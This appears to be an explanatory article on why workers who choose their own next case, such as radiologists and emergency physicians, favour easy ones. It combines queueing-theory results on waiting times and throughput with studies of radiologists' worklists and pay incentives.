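# How reviewers who choose their own next case favor easy ones

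## Queues in which the worker picks the next case

Radiologists, emergency physicians and code reviewers often choose their next case from a list of waiting items. Such a list is a self-selected queue, unlike the line at a bank counter, where whoever has waited longest goes next. Operations researchers have found that workers with self-selected queues often take the items they expect to finish soonest. This habit is called easy-first ordering or, pejoratively, cherry-picking.

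A radiologist might have twelve unread scans. Ten are chest X-rays from a health-screening program, most of them probably normal. The other two are abdominal CT scans from patients with long histories and unexplained pain, and both arrived before any of the X-rays. In the screening cohort of *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, radiologists working without software help took a median of 14 seconds per chest X-ray. Sexauer and Bestler (2022) report in *Time Is Money* that the mean dictation time for an abdominal CT at their hospital in Basel was about 18 minutes. These figures come from different hospitals and measure slightly different things, so the comparison is only rough. At those speeds, she could read all ten X-rays in under three minutes, or spend more than half an hour on the two CTs while the X-rays wait.

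### Who pays for a skipped item

If a radiologist reads the X-rays first, the CTs are delayed. Who is affected by the delay depends on how the department assigns work.

In an assigned queue, a rule or a manager decides who gets which item, and the strictest version presents one item at a time. *What's in a Queue?* (Kagan, 2026) points out that call centers may route the next caller to a suitable agent, and that some warehouses direct their pickers by voice while others give them a list and let them choose the sequence. In emergency medicine, *Emergency Department Rotational Patient Assignment* (Traub, Stewart and colleagues, 2016) compared assignment by an algorithm with the older practice of physicians assigning themselves to patients. Under one-at-a-time assignment, the radiologist would get the older abdominal CT and would have to put in the effort to finish it before she saw anything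 else, while the patients behind that scan waited.

Workers with personal queues are responsible for every case in them but can choose when to do each one. In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez and colleagues (2018) studied radiologists who were randomly assigned cases and could depart from the prescribed sequence. Kagan built a small version of this kind of queue for an online experiment. Participants filled virtual grocery orders of one, three or ten products, and could start with any order on their screen. One sample screen lists five orders in sequence of arrival, with ten, one, three, ten and one products. Participants could not pass orders to anyone else and were paid only after completing all of them, so they eventually had to fill any order they skipped. A radiologist who skips a scan likewise saves herself no work, and the patient waits longer.

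In a shared pool, a radiologist may never have to read the CTs she passes over, because they stay on the list and a colleague may read them first. Lagzi, Quiroga and colleagues (2023), in *Negative externality on service level across priority classes*, studied such a pool, an online platform on which radiologists working from home choose scans. The resentment a shared pool can cause was already the subject of *Cherry picking* (Weiss, 2008), a satirical editorial by a radiologist. Weiss described the worklist that "hapless colleagues" inherit and gave a telltale sign of cherry-picking, a run of more than 20 high-resolution chest CTs that nobody has read. The delay harms patients here too, possibly more than under a personal list, since no one in particular has to answer for it.

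An analysis of nearly 300,000 patient records from emergency medicine, summarized in NEJM Journal Watch, fits this account. Physicians' tendency to take certain kinds of patient disappeared during single coverage, when one physician works alone. A physician working alone has no colleague to take a skipped patient, so that patient is still theirs to see.

Some of the trouble with shared queues, however, may come from the fact that nobody owns the waiting cases, and this part would persist even if workers could not choose among them. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013) examined a California emergency department where patients had waited in a common line and each got a physician only on reaching a bed. The concern was that a physician near the end of a shift could slow down and leave the waiting patients to someone else. Psychologists call this reduced effort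 on shared work social loafing. When part of the department began assigning each patient a physician at triage, the first assessment on arrival, patients' stays became shorter.

Real workplaces mix these arrangements. Some emergency departments give each physician a cluster of rooms and let the physician choose the order of patients within it, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *How Quickly Do You See an ER Doctor?* (2016). Radiology departments can show each scan to a limited group of readers and widen the group as the scan becomes urgent. *LBA*, a paper on matching patients to medical staff, rejects both extremes as impractical because showing every scan to every reader overloads them with information, and showing each reader a single scan leaves them no autonomy.

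### Terms for time and output

An item's waiting time runs from its arrival until someone starts work on it. Aging is the increase in that time while workers take other items before it. An abdominal CT that arrives at nine and is still unopened at eleven, because workers kept taking newly arrived X-rays first, has aged two hours.

Throughput is the number of items finished per unit of time, with every item counted equally. Ten chest X-rays add as much to it as ten abdominal CTs, so a reader's throughput can double without the reader doing any more work. Hospital studies also use the term "throughput time" for how long a patient spends in the system, which Song and colleagues measured from arrival until discharge or a request for a hospital bed.

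Utilization is the share of a worker's available time that arriving work would fill. If the scans that arrive in an average hour take 45 minutes to read, utilization is 75 percent. At low utilization, the list empties now and then, so even a scan that readers keep skipping eventually gets read.

A deviation is the choice of any item other than the one at the head of the list. Easy-first ordering covers only deviations to an easier item. On Kagan's sample screen, a participant who skips the ten-product order at the top has deviated, but has picked something easier only if they choose the one-product order below it rather than the other ten-product order. Kagan uses "cherry-picking" only for choosing a job smaller than the oldest one waiting.

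### What counts as easy

Workers choose an item before doing the work, so an easy item is one they expect to take little time and effort. Experienced people are often confident in these forecasts. For example, a speaker in Health Imaging's *How to prevent cherry picking on radiology worklists* said that anyone who has been around for a while knows which scans will be "stopper cases".

An "easy" case can be one that is short, takes little effort, involves little uncertainty, or pays well for the effort. These qualities often go together. A simple wrist injury, for example, is usually quick to treat, undemanding and clear. But a case can have some of these qualities without the others, and then a worker's choice depends on which ones they want.

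*The psychology of task management* (Rusou, Amar and Ayal, 2020) describes an experiment by Kool and colleagues in which the less demanding course of action was the one with fewer switches between tasks. Participants preferred it even when they believed it would make the session longer.

A short item can still be uncertain. Reading a normal chest X-ray may take seconds, yet the radiologist has to be willing to say that there is no disease to find. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes this as a critical skill, which some regard as more difficult than identifying pathology. A long task can also be clear. In Rusou and colleagues' own experiment, participants looked up apartment data in a printed price list. The large task required nine pieces of data and the small one required three, but nothing about the large task was unclear.

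In the same experiment, small tasks were shorter but earned fewer points per look-up. A small task took three look-ups and earned one point, while a large task took nine and earned four. Most participants with a free choice still began with a small task.

American radiologists earn credit, and often money, for each procedure according to its relative value units (RVUs), a measure of physician work. One RVU was worth $33.59 in 2022, according to WVU Today's *As patients wait for imaging results, WVU research links delays* (2023). Credit depends on the type of procedure and isn't adjusted for the difficulty of a particular scan. In *The Composite Severity Score for Lumbar Spine MRI*, Caton, Wiggins and colleagues (2021) found that the severity of degenerative disease on a lower-back scan predicts how long a radiologist spends on it, a difference that RVUs don't reflect. *Clinical AI in Radiology*,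 a review of the field, also criticizes the system for paying the same whether a case is straightforward or takes substantial mental effort. A radiologist who wants to earn more therefore has reason to choose cases by their pay-to-work ratio, the credit a case brings divided by the effort it takes, which can be high even for a long scan.

Researchers have not settled on one measure of ease, and the measures they use are not interchangeable. In *Task Selection and Workload*, KC, Staats and colleagues (2017) define easy tasks as quicker and less mentally demanding, but in their hospital data an easy patient is one with a less severe condition (low acuity). Ibanez and colleagues use expected completion time, Kagan uses the number of products, and Lagzi and colleagues use pay relative to workload. The Wisconsin study compares patients' main complaints, and those that residents (physicians in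 training) picked up soonest tended to have little medical ambiguity.

 A resident who avoids unclear complaints may not mind a long visit, and a radiologist who hunts for well-paid scans may pick long ones.

### What easy-first ordering resembles

Triage by urgency also puts some items ahead of their turn, because waiting would harm some patients more than others. Residents learn to treat patients by clinical severity and then, among those of comparable severity, in order of arrival, according to the Wisconsin School of Business. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes software that moves scans of suspected emergencies up the worklist, and cites one deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. To distinguish triage from cherry-picking, a researcher can compare items of equal urgency or look for cases in which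 workers chose less urgent items first. The patients whom KC and colleagues class as easy are the less sick ones, so a preference for them cannot be triage. On the platform that Lagzi and colleagues studied, radiologists took better-paying scans of lower priority while scans of higher priority waited, although WVU Today reports no sign that they neglected medically urgent ones.

Specialization is harder to separate from a preference for easy cases. A radiologist who specializes in brain imaging and takes the brain scans is using her training, and the American College of Radiology's *Prioritization of Exams* includes subspecialty expertise among the information that could help order a worklist. But she probably also reads brain scans faster than her colleagues. KC and colleagues note that Ibanez and colleagues identified the shortest task separately for each radiologist, so the same scan could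 be short for one reader and long for another. On that measure, a preference for short tasks may be partly a preference for familiar ones. Difficult brain scans offer a better test, since a specialist takes those too, while someone looking for easy work leaves them on the list.

Suppose a reviewer who usually finishes six items an hour finishes nine on a busy afternoon. She may have spent less time on each, or she may have left the long ones for later, and her throughput is the same either way. Earlier research mostly attributed such increases to people working faster under load. KC and colleagues proposed that people also choose easier tasks more often as workload rises, which they called task completion bias.

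Comparing times on items of the same kind separates these explanations, and both applied in Kagan's experiment. After adjusting for order size, participants finished almost five seconds faster when a new order had arrived in the previous ten seconds than when none had arrived for more than a minute. They also picked an easier order about 28 percent of the time within half a minute of an arrival, compared with 11 percent after a minute without one.

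Those participants were filling pretend grocery orders for five cents each. Field data are needed to show whether professionals do the same with patients and scans, once urgency, expertise and speed are accounted for, and how much waiting and lost output result. The reasons matter too, because better pay rates will do little to change the choices of someone who is avoiding uncertainty. The question has recently become relevant to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. These supervisors may work from an agent-approval dashboard, a screen listing the agents' proposed actions or finished work that await a person's decision. If the screen shows ten routine requests and two long, unclear ones, the supervisor faces much the same choice as the radiologist with her twelve scans, but the evidence from hospitals may not apply.

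## What taking easy items first does to waiting times and output

If nobody adds to the list, doing the quickest items first gives the shortest average wait. The radiologist with ten X-rays and two CTs spends 14 seconds on each X-ray and 18 minutes on each CT. If she reads the CTs first, scans wait an average of 32 minutes before she opens them. If she reads the X-rays first, the average is under 3 minutes, because each X-ray starts 36 minutes sooner and each CT starts only 2 minutes and 20 seconds later.

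Doing the shortest jobs first minimizes the sum of all the jobs' finishing times. This shortest-processing-time rule goes back to Smith's *Various optimizers for single-stage production* (1956). *Lecture 3* (2009), from a university course on scheduling theory, proves it by swapping neighboring jobs. Suppose a worker does a long job right before a short one. If the worker reverses them, the short job finishes earlier by the length of the long one, and the long job finishes later by the length of the short one. Every other job finishes when it did before, because the pair takes the same total time in either order. The sum therefore falls by the difference between the two lengths. Any order except shortest-first contains at least one such pair, so a swap can always improve it.

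Taking the shortest jobs first reduces the total wait but makes long jobs wait longer. The University of Illinois' *Scheduling Jobs to Minimize Average Waiting Time* (2020) gives an example with six jobs that take 3, 4, 1, 8, 2 and 6 units of time. Doing them shortest-first instead of in that order cuts their total wait from 52 units to 36, but raises the longest job's wait from 8 units to 16.

### When new items keep arriving

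When a radiologist in a real department skips a CT, X-rays that arrive later may get read before it. Queueing theory accounts for this by treating arrivals as random, usually as Poisson arrivals. These come at a steady average rate but independently of one another, so a recent arrival doesn't change the chance of another arriving soon. The formulas below also assume one worker and non-preemptive service, meaning that the worker finishes each item before choosing another.

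A new item first has to wait for whatever the worker is already doing. Let R be the average time left on that item, counting zero if the worker is idle. It equals half the sum, over all types of item, of the arrival rate times the average squared service time. Long items count heavily in R because a newcomer is more likely to arrive in the middle of one. If ρ is utilization, the average wait under first-come-first-served is:

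W = R / (1 − ρ)

Now suppose that the worker always takes easy items before hard ones, and within each type takes the oldest first. Let ρ₁ be the share of the worker's time that easy items fill, and ρ₂ the share that hard items fill. The average waits become:

Easy items: W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁)

Hard items: W₂ = R / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)]

In *Priority queues*, Virtamo derives the waiting times by adding up everything a new item has to wait for. An easy item waits for the item in progress and the easy items already on the list. A hard item waits for every item already there and every easy item that arrives while it waits, so the longer it waits, the more easy items get ahead of it.

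Reordering the list moves waiting from one type of item to another, within a limit that Kleinrock (1965) proved in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*. If each type's average wait is multiplied by its share of utilization, the sum is the same for every order of service:

ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ = ρR / (1 − ρ)

The law holds because the amount of unfinished work depends only on what has arrived and how long the worker has been busy. *Revisiting Unfairness in Web Server Scheduling* (Gong and Williamson, 2005) illustrates this with 20 requests to a simulated web server. When the server always worked on the request with the least left to do, it never had more than 3 requests outstanding. When it favored the request with the most left, it had up to 11. At any given moment, the number of bytes still to send was the same in both cases.

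If all items take equally long on average, reordering them can't change the average wait. In an example from the Technion's *Recitation 13*, two types of customer have the same average service time, and both wait 14 seconds on average. Giving one type priority cuts its average wait to 7 seconds and raises the other's to about 23, but the overall average is still 14.

The result changes when easy and hard items take different amounts of time. Suppose 20 easy items arrive per hour and take exactly 1 minute each, and 3 hard items arrive per hour and take exactly 10 minutes each. Easy items fill a third of the worker's time and hard items fill half, so utilization is five-sixths, or about 83 percent. R is ½ × (20/60 × 1² + 3/60 × 10²), or 2⅔ minutes.

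Under first-come-first-served, easy and hard items both wait an average of 2⅔ ÷ ⅙ = 16 minutes. Under easy-first, easy items wait an average of 4 minutes and hard items 24. Since there are 20 easy items for every 3 hard ones, the average wait across all items is 6.6 minutes. The conservation law holds, since ⅓ × 4 + ½ × 24 and ⅚ × 16 both equal 13⅓.

The average wait falls by almost 60 percent, but hard items now wait 50 percent longer, which a manager who looked only at the average would miss.

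The possible gain from taking easy items first depends on how much the items differ in length. *How to Schedule Near-Optimally under Real-World Constraints* (Scully and Harchol-Balter, 2021) compares first-come-first-served with the ideal policy of always working on the job with the least time left. It shows that if the longest job takes k times as long as the shortest, the average time from arrival to completion under first-come-first-served is at most k times the ideal. So if hard items take only twice as long as easy ones, even perfect ordering can at most halve that time.

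A worker who can't interrupt an item or foresee what will arrive may also fall well short of the ideal. Someone who starts a ten-minute item just before a burst of one-minute items makes all of them wait. The 2004 paper *SPT is optimally competitive for uniprocessor flow* proves that when the longest item takes ten times as long as the shortest, shortest-first without interruptions can take up to 5.5 times the best achievable total time. No other fixed rule that works without knowledge of future arrivals has a better guarantee.

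Shared pools need separate analysis because several people work at once. In *SRPT for Multiserver Systems*, Grosof, Scully and Harchol-Balter (2018) found that prioritizing the jobs with the least time left is still close to optimal for random arrivals when the servers are nearly fully busy. But for specially constructed sequences of arrivals, it can be arbitrarily worse than the best order.

### When choosing takes time

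The conservation law assumes that the worker is never idle while something is waiting, and that the order in which items are taken doesn't affect how long each one takes. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Queue with priorities* lists both conditions. A person who chooses their own next item can easily break the second, because looking through the list and deciding what to take uses working time.

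Suppose that choosing makes every task in the example longer by the same percentage. The average waits, in minutes, are then:

| How the worker orders the list | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First-come-first-served | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Easy-first, no slowdown | 4 | 24 | 6.6 |
| Easy-first, tasks 5% longer | 4.5 | 36 | 8.7 |
| Easy-first, tasks 13% longer | 5.5 | 94 | 17 |

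The last row uses the slowdown that Ibanez and colleagues measured among radiologists. When tasks take 13 percent longer, the average item waits slightly longer than under first-come-first-served, and hard items wait almost six times as long. The average wait is the same under both methods when the slowdown is about 12.5 percent. At 20 percent, the worker has no spare time and the list grows indefinitely.

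Such small slowdowns matter this much because the worker already had little spare time. A 13 percent slowdown raises utilization from 83 to 94 percent, which cuts the worker's spare time from about 17 percent to 6. The wait for hard items is inversely proportional to that percentage. If half as many items arrived, hard items would wait about 4 minutes at the same slowdown, instead of 94.

These are long-run averages, so a list that starts the morning empty would not reach a 94-minute average wait within one shift. The result also depends on whether choosing causes the slowdown. If tasks took 13 percent longer for some other reason, everyone would wait an average of 58 minutes under first-come-first-served, and the worker would do much better to take easy tasks first.

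### Why output can rise without more work getting done

Throughput is 23 items per hour in every row of that table because all the work that arrives eventually gets done. A slower worker just has less idle time. Taking easy items first can raise throughput only if some work never gets done or if the count stops before the list is empty.

Counting output before all twelve scans are done favors the radiologist who starts with the quick ones. After 20 minutes, a radiologist who began with the X-rays has finished ten scans and one who began with the CTs has finished one, so a comparison at that point would credit the first with ten times the output. After another 18 minutes and 20 seconds, both have finished all twelve.

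Overload has a more lasting effect. Suppose 5 hard items arrive per hour instead of 3, still with 20 easy ones and no slowdown, so 70 minutes of work arrives each hour. A worker who takes easy items first does all 20 in 20 minutes and has time for 4 hard ones, for a total of 24 items an hour. Under first-come-first-served, the worker finishes six-sevenths of each type, about 17.1 easy items and 4.3 hard ones, for a total of 21.4.

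The easy-first worker therefore finishes 12 percent more items, but their backlog grows by one hard item an hour. The first-come-first-served worker's backlog grows by 3.6 items an hour, most of them easy. After eight hours, the easy-first worker has 8 hard items left, and the first-come-first-served worker has about 29 items left, 23 of them easy. Either backlog would take 80 minutes to clear. If both workers stayed late to clear their backlogs, both would have finished 200 items.

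A third worker who took hard items first would finish only 15 items an hour, even though all three work for the full 60 minutes. Counting items is therefore a poor way to compare people who choose their own work from an overloaded list.

Under easy-first, easy items still wait about 5 minutes all day, but a hard item that arrives at the end of the eighth hour waits two hours, because 8 others are ahead of it and they are cleared at 4 an hour. Under first-come-first-served, an item of either type arriving then would wait 80 minutes. If the overload continues, the wait for hard items under easy-first grows without limit.

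There is still a case for taking easy items first when a department can't do all of its work, because leaving the longest jobs undone means the fewest people go without. Gong and Williamson mention this as an advantage of favoring short jobs on overloaded web servers. Whether it is an advantage in a hospital depends on whose jobs are the long ones.

### Whether long items starve

An item starves if it waits indefinitely because shorter ones keep arriving. In the overloaded example, the worker takes hard items in order of arrival, so each one eventually gets its turn, though later arrivals wait longer and longer. If easy items took up the whole hour, the worker would never start a hard one.

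When utilization is below 100 percent, hard items don't starve in this strict sense. Computer scientists have also argued that long jobs usually suffer much less than people fear. *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling* (Bansal and Harchol-Balter, 2001) studied shortest-remaining-processing-time scheduling, in which a server always works on the job with the least time left, interrupting a longer one if necessary. It concentrated on heavy-tailed workloads, where a tiny fraction of very large jobs makes up much of the work, and found the unfairness to large jobs "surprisingly small." According to Yang and Shakkottai's *Asymptotic Evaluation of Delay in the SRPT Scheduler*, that analysis found that at most 1 percent of jobs could expect to take longer than under equal sharing, however busy the server was.

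Harchol-Balter, Schroeder and colleagues then tried it on real web servers in *Size-based Scheduling to Improve Web Performance*. They modified the Linux operating system to send small files, and files with little left to send, first. At a load of 95 percent, only 500 requests out of a million finished later than they would have under the standard system, which shares the connection equally.

They explain that large requests fared so well because, under the new system, each competes only with smaller requests, which make up a modest part of the total load in a heavy-tailed workload. The very largest request has to wait for a gap, but once the server starts on it, its priority rises as the part still to send shrinks.

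This is good evidence about web servers, but it applies only partly to human worklists, mainly because of what the policy was compared with. Bansal and Harchol-Balter compared it with processor sharing, in which a server divides its effort equally among all the jobs present. Long jobs already do badly under that system. In the example with 3 hard items an hour, processor sharing would take an average of 6 minutes to complete an easy item and 60 minutes to complete a hard one, including the wait. Easy-first takes 5 and 34 minutes, so both types finish sooner. But a radiologist doesn't read every scan on her list at once. Her realistic alternative is to take scans in order, which would take an average of 17 minutes for an easy item and 26 for a hard one, so hard items take longer under easy-first.

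Yang and Shakkottai compared shortest-remaining-time scheduling with order of arrival and found that large packets of data had similar delays under both. Their result is for a server with very large capacity that handles a great many independent streams of data, which is very different from one person working through a list. A skipped scan also makes no progress while it waits, so it doesn't rise in priority as a partly sent file does.

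Dividing one formula by the other shows that taking easy items first multiplies the wait for hard items by 1 / (1 − ρ₁), relative to first-come-first-served. The increase depends only on ρ₁, the share of time that easy items take up. In the worked example that share is a third, so hard items wait 1.5 times as long. In a heavy-tailed workload, small jobs take up little of the server's time, so large jobs wait only slightly longer.

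When a list is mostly routine work, taking easy items first makes hard items wait much longer. Suppose 45 easy items arrive per hour and a hard one arrives every two hours on average, with the same task lengths as before. Utilization is still 83 percent, but easy items now take up three-quarters of the worker's time. Easy-first raises the average wait for hard items from 4.75 minutes to 19, while the overall average falls only from 4.75 minutes to 3.3.

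Harchol-Balter and Scully, in *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners*, say the claim that long jobs get fair treatment holds only if utilization is not too high. They add that the order of work matters much less when new jobs arrive only after earlier ones are finished. Programmers who each wait for approval of one change before submitting the next create this kind of queue. Because each person has only one item outstanding, fewer short items can get stuck behind a long one.

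### When delaying a hard item costs more

If some delays do more harm than others, the c-mu rule gives the best order. It multiplies the harm from a minute's delay to an item (c) by the rate at which the worker can complete such items (μ, or mu), and puts the item with the highest product first. This is the same as shortest-first when all delays are equally harmful, and it puts the item most harmed by delay first when all items are equally long.

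In the worked example, the worker can complete one easy item per minute or a tenth of a hard one. Hard items should therefore go first if delaying one costs more than ten times as much per minute as delaying an easy one. The total cost of an hour's arrivals, counting each minute of delay to an easy item as 1, would be:

| Cost of delaying a hard item for a minute | Easy-first | First-come-first-served | Hard-first |
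|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 440 | 560 | 720 |
| 10 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 20 | 1,520 | 1,280 | 960 |

At a cost of 10, the order makes no difference, as the conservation law implies. At 20, easy-first is the worst of the three orders, even though it has by far the shortest average wait. Hard-first cuts the wait for hard items to about 5 minutes but makes easy ones wait 32 minutes.

The ratio can be much higher than ten. For the radiologist's scans, each minute of delay would have to do about 77 times as much harm for a CT as for an X-ray to justify reading the CT first. That seems plausible if the CT might show internal bleeding and the X-rays are routine screening, but less so if the CT is for a patient who has had the same pain for years.

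These comparisons assume that each minute of delay does as much harm as the last, but the second hour of waiting may do more harm than the first. *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs* (Van Mieghem, 1994) extended the rule to cases where the harm per minute grows as an item ages. The worker looks at the oldest item of each type, estimates the harm from one more minute of waiting, and multiplies that by the completion rate for that type. Van Mieghem proved that this comes close to minimizing the total harm from delay when the system is running near full capacity.

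Suppose the cost of another minute is proportional to the time an item has already waited, at the same rate for both types. A ten-minute item that has waited 50 minutes then goes ahead of any one-minute item that has waited less than 5. Rules that promote old items have a similar effect. Van Mieghem notes that manufacturers often rush through orders that have waited too long, and takes this as evidence that the cost of another minute rises as an order ages.

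## Radiologists who reorder a list or choose from a shared pool

Reading quick scans first would shorten the average wait if choosing the next case took no time. In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez and colleagues studied 2.4 million readings by doctors who each had their own list, and found that the doctors lost time by reading out of order. Lagzi and colleagues studied 2.1 million scans on a platform where radiologists chose from a shared pool, and found that their choices kept other people's patients waiting.

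### Skipping ahead on a personal list

The doctors in the Ibanez study worked alone at workstations for a large radiology outsourcing firm, reading X-rays, CT scans, MRIs and ultrasounds. A central system assigned them cases at random, according to Quartz's *Giving employees flexibility is all the rage*. The firm's implicit policy was that doctors should read cases in the order they received them, but they read cases out of order more than 42 percent of the time. That figure is a share of cases, although Torres (2017), in *We are all terrible at managing our own time, scientists prove*, gives it as a share of radiologists.

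The data are from 2005–2007, when the firm processed 2,766,209 cases. Three of the authors had earlier studied 97 radiologists who read more than 2.7 million images from 1,431 hospitals, according to AuntMinnie's *Familiarity with hospital improves teleradiology reading*. Those radiologists probably worked for the same firm.

Doctors skipped ahead to cases they expected to finish soonest and to cases similar to the one they had just read. For example, a doctor might read all the chest X-rays on the list together. The online appendix to *Discretionary Task Ordering* shows that doctors also deviated more from the list order when their lists were longer or more varied. The number of images in a case made no clear difference.

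Experienced doctors deviated more often. Each year at the firm raised the likelihood of a deviation by 18.4 percent, according to Torres.

### Separating the choice from its circumstances

A simple comparison of cases read in and out of order could mislead, because slower doctors might skip around more, or a doctor might skip around more on days when she is already tired and slow.

Random assignment helps because nobody at the firm could give the hard cases to the doctors who were best at them. But doctors still decided when to skip ahead, so Ibanez and colleagues also used instrumental variables, which affect whether people make a choice but affect the outcome only through that choice.

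Suppose a radiologist's next case is an abdominal CT. Some mornings the case after it is a quick wrist X-ray, and other mornings the list has only more abdominal CTs. She is more likely to skip ahead when the X-ray is there, and its presence has nothing to do with how fast she is working. If readings take longer when the list happens to include a quicker case, the extra skipping is probably the cause.

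The authors estimated two equations together, one for whether the doctor deviated and one for reading time. Only the deviation equation includes whether the list offered a chance to take the shortest case, whether it offered a chance to take a similar case, and which type of case came first. The reading-time equation has a separate term for each radiologist and each type of case, so it compares each doctor with herself and each case with others of its type. It also adjusts for the number of images and the length and variety of the list.

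The equations' residuals were slightly negatively correlated, at about −0.04 in most versions, so doctors were a little more likely to skip ahead when they were already working faster than the model predicted. A simple comparison would therefore have slightly understated how much skipping ahead slowed them down.

The method has two weak points. First, a doctor may look over a tempting list and then take the first case anyway, so the model's estimate of the time lost to deviations could include time that doctors also lost on cases they read in order. Second, random assignment determines only which cases arrive. A doctor who has read easy cases first all morning has a harder list by noon, so her chances to deviate depend partly on her earlier choices.

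### What a deviation costs

Press accounts of the working paper reported that cases took 13 percent longer when doctors read them out of order. Experienced doctors lost less time, but even the most experienced lost some, according to Quartz. Health Imaging reported the authors' calculation that reading in order would have saved the firm 2,494 hours a year and raised its annual profits by 3 percent.

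Dividing those hours by the number of out-of-order cases gives about 15 to 25 seconds per case, depending on whether the data cover two full years or three. A doctor could plausibly spend that long looking through a list. Ibanez, the lead author, told Quartz that searching the queue and deciding what to do next takes longer than people realize.

This explanation works only if the recorded reading time includes the time spent choosing. The appendix doesn't define reading time, but two of its results suggest that it was measured from the end of one case to the end of the next. When the authors shortened the break that separates two shifts from eight hours to 20 minutes, which divides the same work into more shifts, about 30,000 cases dropped out of the analysis. That would happen if the first case of each shift had no earlier case to time it from. Cases they marked as a "restart" also took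 more than twice as long, perhaps because the recorded time included part of a pause.

If so, the measured time would also have included phone calls and coffee breaks. If doctors tended to pick an easy case after a short pause, the pause would look like extra time caused by the choice, unless the restart term accounted for it.

The appendix reports effects on the logarithm of reading time, so a coefficient of b means that reading time changes by a factor of e^b. For a deviation to the shortest case on the list, three coefficients apply: 0.0882 for deviating, 0.0165 for reading the shortest case, and 0.0369 for doing both at once. They add up to 0.1416, an increase of 15.2 percent. The other combinations, from the same version of the model, are:

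| Type of case | Read in order | Read out of order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither the shortest nor similar to the last one | baseline | +9.2% |
| Shortest on the list | +1.7% | +15.2% |
| Similar to the last one | −1.0% | +6.3% |

These figures are for a doctor with no experience at the firm. Each unit of experience reduces the loss from deviating by about one percentage point. The unit is probably a year, in which case a doctor with two years' experience would lose about 7 percent on an ordinary deviation instead of 9.

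Picking the shortest case slowed radiologists the most. This may be partly because the same delay is a larger share of a short reading. Searching for 20 seconds adds 11 percent to a three-minute reading but less than 2 percent to an 18-minute one. Radiologists may also have to compare more of the list to find the shortest case.

Doctors lost more time grouping similar cases than they gained from reading them together. They read a similar case 1 percent faster when it happened to come up next, but when they went looking for one, it took 6.3 percent longer than an ordinary case read in order. The similarity offset only about a third of the time that reading out of order usually adds.

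The sizes of these losses are less certain than their ranking. When the researchers added a term for each hospital to the deviation equation, the estimated loss from an ordinary deviation fell from about 9 percent to 5 percent. The loss from picking the shortest case fell to 11 percent, and the loss from picking a similar case fell to 2.4 percent.

Doctors also read more slowly just after reading the shortest case on the list. The next case took 3.3 percent longer, the one after that 1.0 percent, and the third 0.4 percent. The authors found no longer-term effect of past deviations on speed.

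The 13 percent slowdown applies only to the 42 percent of cases that doctors read out of order, so the average slowdown across all cases was probably closer to 5 percent. With a 5 percent slowdown in the earlier worked example, taking easy items first still nearly halved the average wait, but hard items waited more than twice as long. The firm's doctors may therefore have shortened the average wait even though they lost some time by reordering, but reading times alone can't show whether they did.

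### Choosing from a shared pool

Lagzi and colleagues' data cover 251 procedures at 62 hospitals, read by 115 remote radiologists from 2014 to 2017, according to Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads*.

Hospitals gave each scan one of four priorities. "Hyperacute" meant that the patient's life was in danger. Almost two-thirds of the scans were "stat", for conditions that were acute but not life-threatening. "Expedited" scans had little clinical urgency but were delaying something, such as the discharge of a patient whose bed someone else needed. "Routine" scans had no urgency.

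Hospital radiologists usually receive a salary, but remote radiologists often earn a piece rate, a fixed amount per scan however long it takes. They typically also have annual productivity targets and earn bonuses for exceeding them, according to West Virginia University.

Suppose a routine scan and an expedited scan each earn one RVU, the unit of credit for physician work, but the routine scan takes five minutes to read and the expedited one takes ten. A radiologist paid per RVU earns twice as much per minute from the routine scan. If she leaves the expedited scan in the pool, she may never have to read it, but the other radiologists who share the pool have the same reason to skip it.

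The data fit this account. Low-priority scans with a higher expected pay-to-work ratio had significantly shorter turnaround times. Reading took up little of the total turnaround, so the authors concluded that radiologists were picking these scans up sooner, not just reading them faster.

Attractive low-priority scans were also associated with longer turnaround times for higher-priority scans and a greater chance that those scans would be late. Economists call this a negative externality, a harm that one person's choice imposes on others. Here, the radiologist earns better pay by choosing a scan that makes another patient wait.

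The expedited class had the highest percentage of delayed scans, and some of the delays were long. Quiroga, a co-author, stressed that the data are not evidence that radiologists were neglecting medically urgent scans.

Expedited scans may have suffered most because hospitals define them as clinically no more urgent than routine ones. A radiologist who would never leave an acutely ill patient waiting for better pay might see little harm in leaving an expedited scan. But expedited scans are supposed to be read before routine ones, so treating one as routine can make it late. A radiologist working from home doesn't see that the delay keeps a patient in the hospital who could have left, while another patient waits for the bed.

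The evidence that attractive scans caused the delays is weaker than the evidence that radiologists preferred them. Radiologists chose their own scans instead of receiving them at random, so busy nights could also explain the delays. A busy night could both fill the pool with well-paid routine scans and make expedited ones late. An analysis has to account for how busy the platform was before it can attribute the delays to radiologists' choices.

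### When the price doesn't match the work

According to West Virginia University, the problem probably arises because RVUs don't reflect the time and effort that scans take. If radiologists were paid for each scan in proportion to the work it took, they would have no financial reason to prefer one scan to another.

A radiologist can take advantage of a mismatch between pay and work only if she can see it. A worklist normally shows the type of procedure, so if one kind of scan generally pays too much for the work, she can pick it without opening any cases.

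Easy cases are harder to pick out among scans of the same type. In *On Cherry-Picking the Easy Radiology Reads, Part 1* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2011), a radiologist complains that a normal CT that takes three minutes pays the same as a complicated one that takes half an hour and carries more legal risk. But she discovers that a scan is complicated only after opening it. To avoid such scans, she would have to open them, look, and put them back, which takes unpaid time.

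Correcting the prices would require knowing how long scans take to read, which hospitals have rarely recorded. Forsberg, Rosipko and Sunshine (2017) wrote that this left radiologists' output per unit of time largely unknown, and they extracted reading times from the usage logs of the software that stores and displays scans. Quiroga thinks realigning the whole system would be too costly and suggests limiting which scans radiologists can see.

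Mispricing also makes it hard to compare radiologists who share a pool. Someone who takes the well-paid scans raises her own apparent productivity and lowers her colleagues', as the radiology executive Bergey told Health Imaging. Bergey would rather base credit on reading time and the complexity of the scan, including factors such as the patient's age.

### A cost to the doctor and a cost to other patients

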